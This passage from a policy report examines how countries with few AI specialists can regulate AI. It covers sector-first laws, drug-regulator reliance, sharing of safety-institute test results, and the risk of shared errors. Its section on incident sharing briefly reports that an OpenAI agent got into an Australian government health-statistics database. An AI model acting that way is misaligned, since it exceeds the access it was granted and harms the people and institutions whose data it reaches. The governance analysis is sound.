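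A country could also pursue the Act's aims by other means. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analyses 327 documents from four international forums, including the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. It argues that different rules can achieve the same aim. To reduce bias, for example, the EU relies on legal duties and ASEAN on voluntary standards. The paper also treats training and help from other members as a form of enforcement. The documents show that the forums share many aims, but not whether voluntary standards reduce bias as much as legal duties do.

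### By phase or by sector

A government with few specialists can pass a broad law and phase in its duties, as the EU and Vietnam did, or start by regulating two or three sectors. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) recommend phasing in duties for countries with little capacity. They work at a university in China, whose government promotes its own approach to AI governance, but Europe's own critics give similar advice on this point.

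Phasing in a law's duties gives companies notice and one set of definitions, but a deadline can arrive before the regulator is ready, as happened in Europe. A law could avoid this by starting each duty six months after the regulator is staffed and the relevant standard is published. A government could then avoid applying the law by never funding the regulator, so the law should also set a final date that only parliament can move.

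Chowdhury and Das prefer to start with a few sectors, one well-funded regulator, training for civil servants, and government databases that work together. Connected databases matter for AI in public services, but a bank supervisor can check how a lender uses AI without them. The Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people, don't plan to create a new regulator. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI part of the government's digital strategy, wants to train the existing financial regulator and the ombudsman to handle AI.

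Regulating AI in one sector first requires fewer people. If each of Bangladesh's seven proposed bodies began with a dozen officials, the country would need 84. A dozen trained specialists at the central bank could start with lending, where the supervisor already knows the companies and can inspect them. Large banks also have more bargaining power over foreign AI providers than a single clinic does. For most countries with few specialists, starting with a sector like lending looks safer than passing a broad law before having the staff to enforce it.

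But some harms don't belong to any sector with a capable regulator. Chowdhury and Das mention deepfakes used against women and police facial recognition without legal authority, and a bank supervisor can't deal with either. A country could add a few narrow bans that ordinary courts can apply. Deepfake victims often know about the deepfake and can complain, but people whom the police have secretly identified usually don't know it happened. Schwab and colleagues found that 27 of the 39 absolute bans in their sample had no stated way of detecting a breach. A ban on unauthorised facial recognition should therefore require the police to log every search and let judges and defence lawyers see the log.

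## Sharing or relying on another country's institute instead of copying it

A country that can hire only a dozen AI specialists can use what foreign testers find instead of assigning all its specialists to a small copy of the British institute. Its own specialists can then work on questions that foreign testers are unlikely to answer, such as which of its hospitals run software that a new model can break into.

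| Arrangement | What the country gets | What it still has to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using another institute's findings | Results without a laboratory | Read them critically and decide what to do | Institutes publish some results; close partners may see more |
| Joint testing by agreement | A say in how the tests work | Supply testers and computing power | The international network has run three exercises |
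| Regional institute | A laboratory that several countries pay for | Agree on its location, budget and priorities | The EU AI Office, which is also a regulator; an African institute is a proposal |
| Specialist institute | Expertise in one danger or language group | Get everything else from partners | Partial: Korea, for example, has helped create tests for its own language and crimes |
| International body | Common standards and perhaps inspections | Persuade the developers' home countries to take part | A proposal |

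### How drug regulators use each other's work

Drug regulators have long relied on assessments by regulators in other countries, a practice they call regulatory reliance. The World Health Organization (WHO), as quoted in *Reliance into Action*, defines it as giving "significant weight to assessments performed by another regulatory authority or trusted institution" when reaching one's own decision. Some authorities do this unilaterally, while others divide the work or agree to recognise each other's results.

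South Africa's regulator uses a shortened review for some new drugs and generics. Combined with WHO's guidance, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The regulator decides which foreign authorities it trusts.
2. The company that wants to sell the drug submits its application together with the foreign authority's assessment reports.
3. Assessors check that the drug is the same one the foreign authority approved.
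4. They review selected critical areas themselves and consider local conditions, such as how doctors there usually treat the disease.
5. The regulator makes its own decision and answers for it.
6. After approval it watches for side effects and inspects local distribution. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists these among the tasks that no foreign authority can do for it.

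*Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* reports that South African assessors said the short review saved time. But they needed the complete, unredacted reports to be sure they were looking at the same product, and some foreign authorities redacted more than others. Regulators interviewed for *A Mixed Methods Study to Explore Relevant Metrics for a Results Framework* also wanted to see how their counterparts weighed the evidence, even when both followed the same technical standards. Well-resourced regulators seldom relied on other regulators' approval decisions.

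Drug regulators now commonly rely on approvals from other countries. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 13 of 20 regulators either accept an earlier foreign approval directly or use it to shorten their own review, according to *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products*. WHO runs a similar scheme for diagnostic tests with 41 national authorities. Countries have registered 38 products through it, in 71 days on average.

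These figures measure use and speed, and are only weak evidence of whether the regulators decided well. The Latin American study warns that reliance can also lead to "indiscriminate approval of products with unknown benefit". Avoiding this requires the trusted regulator to use good evidence, and the borrower to adapt the decision to local conditions and have a team strong enough to respond if new evidence contradicts the original assessment.

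### Would reliance work for AI?

Suppose the British institute tells a foreign health ministry that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. The ministry's experts would first check that the version going on sale is the one the British tested, since the developer may have changed its safeguards in the final week before release. They would ask whether the testers had switched the safeguards off, how many runs succeeded and what software the simulated hospital used. With access to the model, they could repeat a few runs on their own hospitals' software. The ministry would then decide for itself whether to take any systems offline.

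The hardest step to copy from drug regulation is getting companies to hand over foreign reports. A drug company does so because it can't sell the drug without approval. An AI developer can release a model in most countries without asking anyone, so it gains little by letting a ministry read a critical report. Governments could create an incentive through their purchasing, for example by letting public hospitals buy only models whose developers agree to share the reports with the health ministry.

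Speed is another difficulty, because testers usually have much less than 71 days before a model's release. But fast-changing products don't rule out reliance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) recommends it for medical devices partly because the technology develops quickly and regulators are short of resources.

### What institutes can tell one another

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how much harm a leak would do and whether it belongs to a developer. The sorting reflects British and American interests, so it gives other countries some idea of what to expect when they ask for information.

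| Thurnherr's advice | Information |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole network | Lessons about running an institute, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and test results once the model is on sale |
| Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with trusted allies | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers |

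A ministry trying to protect hospitals most needs pre-release test results, but Thurnherr would keep these from the network. One reason is that if a British tester's report reached a developer's competitors, the developer could stop giving the institute access to its models, which the institute has no power to demand. The other is that a full account of how testers brought out a dangerous ability could also teach an attacker how to do it.

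A short warning would avoid some of this. The British could tell the ministry that a model due for release at the end of the month can exploit a certain hospital program, without naming the model or describing the method. The ministry couldn't check the claim, so it should use such warnings mainly for precautions that cause little disruption, like installing updates. It would want to see the evidence before shutting down an emergency department's computer system.

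Under the partnership they renewed on 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada can share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, according to the Cabinet Office. They will also hold regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities and testing methods, and develop standards that let each recognise good security practice in the other. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so neither country can yet plan its testing around the other's.

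Norway is outside Five Eyes. Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed a month later, sets out plans for the British institute and its partner AI Norway to share testing practice and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement mentions no arrangement for sensitive test results and creates no legal obligations. It is a modest start, but it costs little and gives officials a contact in the other country.

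Countries without a bilateral agreement may benefit more from the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). On 9 November, nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository. The declaration sets no deadline and does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

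Incidents may be easier to share than test results, because the affected country has a strong claim to know what happened. On 23 September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). At a UN Security Council meeting on frontier AI the same day, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to exchange warnings (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so even rivals seem able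 to agree on incidents.

### An African institute and a Korean referee

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) propose an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, an early warning system and a yearly forum at the African Union. Only 26.8% of the states they measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They found no dedicated institute on the continent, although Kenya had joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

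The case for sharing is strong where countries have a language in common. People in Kenya, Tanzania and several neighbouring countries speak Swahili, so one good set of Swahili tests could serve all of them. Developers might also take a request from a large group of countries more seriously than one from Rwanda alone. The Caribbean Regulatory System is a precedent from medicine regulation, and *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process* examines its centralised assessments. A national authority that relies on such an assessment remains responsible for its own decision.

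But African governments are also setting up separate bodies. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). Eswatini has launched a standards centre that is meant to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). In July, six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared governance framework, in an effort led by the advocacy group Niyel (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). These bodies could become partners of a regional institute or compete with it for the same few specialists. Countries that share a language could start by building and running one set of tests before the whole continent agrees on where to put an institute.

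The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their most important AI systems, so a third country might have to do it. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Kim Myung-joo, who directs South Korea's AI safety institute, says Korea would volunteer. He calls this a hope for now, and says Korea would first need frontier technology and the skill to evaluate it.

Korea may find it easier to develop the necessary skill than to be accepted as a tester. It is a military ally of the United States, so China might not accept it as neutral, and in September the US government was reluctant to let even British testers see new American models first. A team from several countries might be more acceptable to both sides. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean firm ThinkforBL, suggests that Korea could try out international standards in its own industries and public services and report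 which ones work, which wouldn't require anyone's permission. This would make Korea a specialist whose results other institutes have reason to want.

### The September call for international oversight

The widest proposal came from a group of national leaders at the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and Teraz.sk reported that about 30 had signed by 2 November (*Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*, 2026).

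The call has three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

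The second request would help a country without an institute most directly, but the call's signatories assigned no money to it and didn't specify who would make testing mandatory. They could require testing in their own markets, but they didn't promise to. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor quoted in Eriksen's *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026), said the call "has no real power".

The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, had not signed when Stanciuc wrote, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, but that text is weaker. Its signatories ask developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate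 to the risk" and propose no new institution.

An international body without the United States could still test open-weight models for its members, publish methods and help them agree on joint conditions of sale. The choice of host organization would matter. *Safer together* compared possible hosts for the network's secretariat and predicted that the UN or the OECD would give it more credibility with countries that lack institutes, but would also slow it down and make it harder for developers to share models. A country shouldn't delay its own plans in the hope that an international body will open soon.

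### What sharing saves and what it risks

A team that tests four models a year for hacking skills might cost $4.2 million. If ten countries each had one, they would spend $42 million, much of it repeating the same work. If they instead shared a $10 million institute and each kept three specialists at home for a total of about $630,000 per country, they would spend about $16.3 million, and the shared institute could afford a larger team than any of them had alone.

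The risk is that all ten believe the same mistake. If one institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and everyone relies on it, there is a 20% chance that everyone misses it. Three institutes whose errors were independent would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But three institutes that use the same software don't make independent errors. The chance that all three miss the ability is then:

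P = c + (1 − c)m³

Here c is the chance that a flaw in the shared software hides the ability from every institute, and m is the chance that an institute otherwise misses it for reasons of its own. If c is 10% and m is 11%, each institute alone misses the ability about 20% of the time. All three miss it together 10.1% of the time, and a fourth institute with the same software would hardly lower that figure. Adding a second tester with different methods helps much more than adding several with the same ones.

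Thurnherr also warns that research could become a "monoculture" if institutes avoid all duplication, and that a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. Some duplication is therefore worth funding. In 2024, for example, the network discovered the differences in its maths scoring because three institutes had run the same questions.

Partners can also stop sharing. *Safer together* favours specialisation because it reduces competition for scarce staff, but warns that political shifts could end the cooperation. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without British testing, so any ministry that relied on Britain for warnings would not have received one.

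Dependence can also build slowly. *Trust Beyond Borders* examines how much freedom drug regulators in poorer countries have when they rely on European or American assessments. They can legally reject a foreign assessment, but they often lack the staff to produce a different one. A health ministry could test its independence by asking when it last questioned a foreign finding, and who would do the assessments if the partner stopped sending reports.

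### Choosing an arrangement

A government can narrow the choice by answering four questions in order.

1. Which local risks require a decision, and would a foreign test result settle it? English-language tests of hacking ability travel well, but tests of safeguards in the local language have to come from people who speak it.
2. Does the country have a frontier developer, or something that developers want? If so, it can try to test models before release. If not, it should first ask other institutes for their results.
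3. How many specialists can it hire and keep? About ten can test a few models for one danger. Three or four can check foreign reports and run some local tests. With fewer, the country should train people and join others.
4. Who may act on a foreign finding, and does the law let officials keep it confidential? A partner won't send sensitive results to a ministry that might have to publish them.

The numbers in the third question are rough. South Korea and Rwanda show how far apart the answers can be.

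| | South Korea | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Local risks | Fraud that exploits Korean rental deposits; weaker safeguards in Korean | For example, medical chatbots that give bad advice in Kinyarwanda |
| Developers | Domestic firms aiming for the frontier; foreign firms with many Korean users | None at the frontier |
| Staff | An institute since November 2024 | A national AI agency, approved in June 2026 |
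| Legal powers | Duties for frontier systems, with a compute threshold that exempts many | A policy from 2023, without a general AI law |

Korea should keep a full institute because it has domestic models to test and foreign institutes are unlikely to look for jeonse fraud. It can still rely on British results for much of the English-language work on hacking, check a sample of them with tests it designs itself, and offer its Korean tests in return. Korean organisations lost access to Mythos in June, so Korea also has good reason to arrange a second source.

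Rwanda would gain little from building a cyber range. Its new agency could start with three or four people who read foreign evaluations for the health ministry and test the chatbots that Rwandan clinics plan to buy. The government could seek a bilateral agreement for early warnings. It could also work with its neighbours to write tests in Swahili, and an African institute could later take over that work. If no partner will send warnings, the ministry should assume that each new frontier model makes cyberattacks easier and have hospitals install software updates without waiting for proof.
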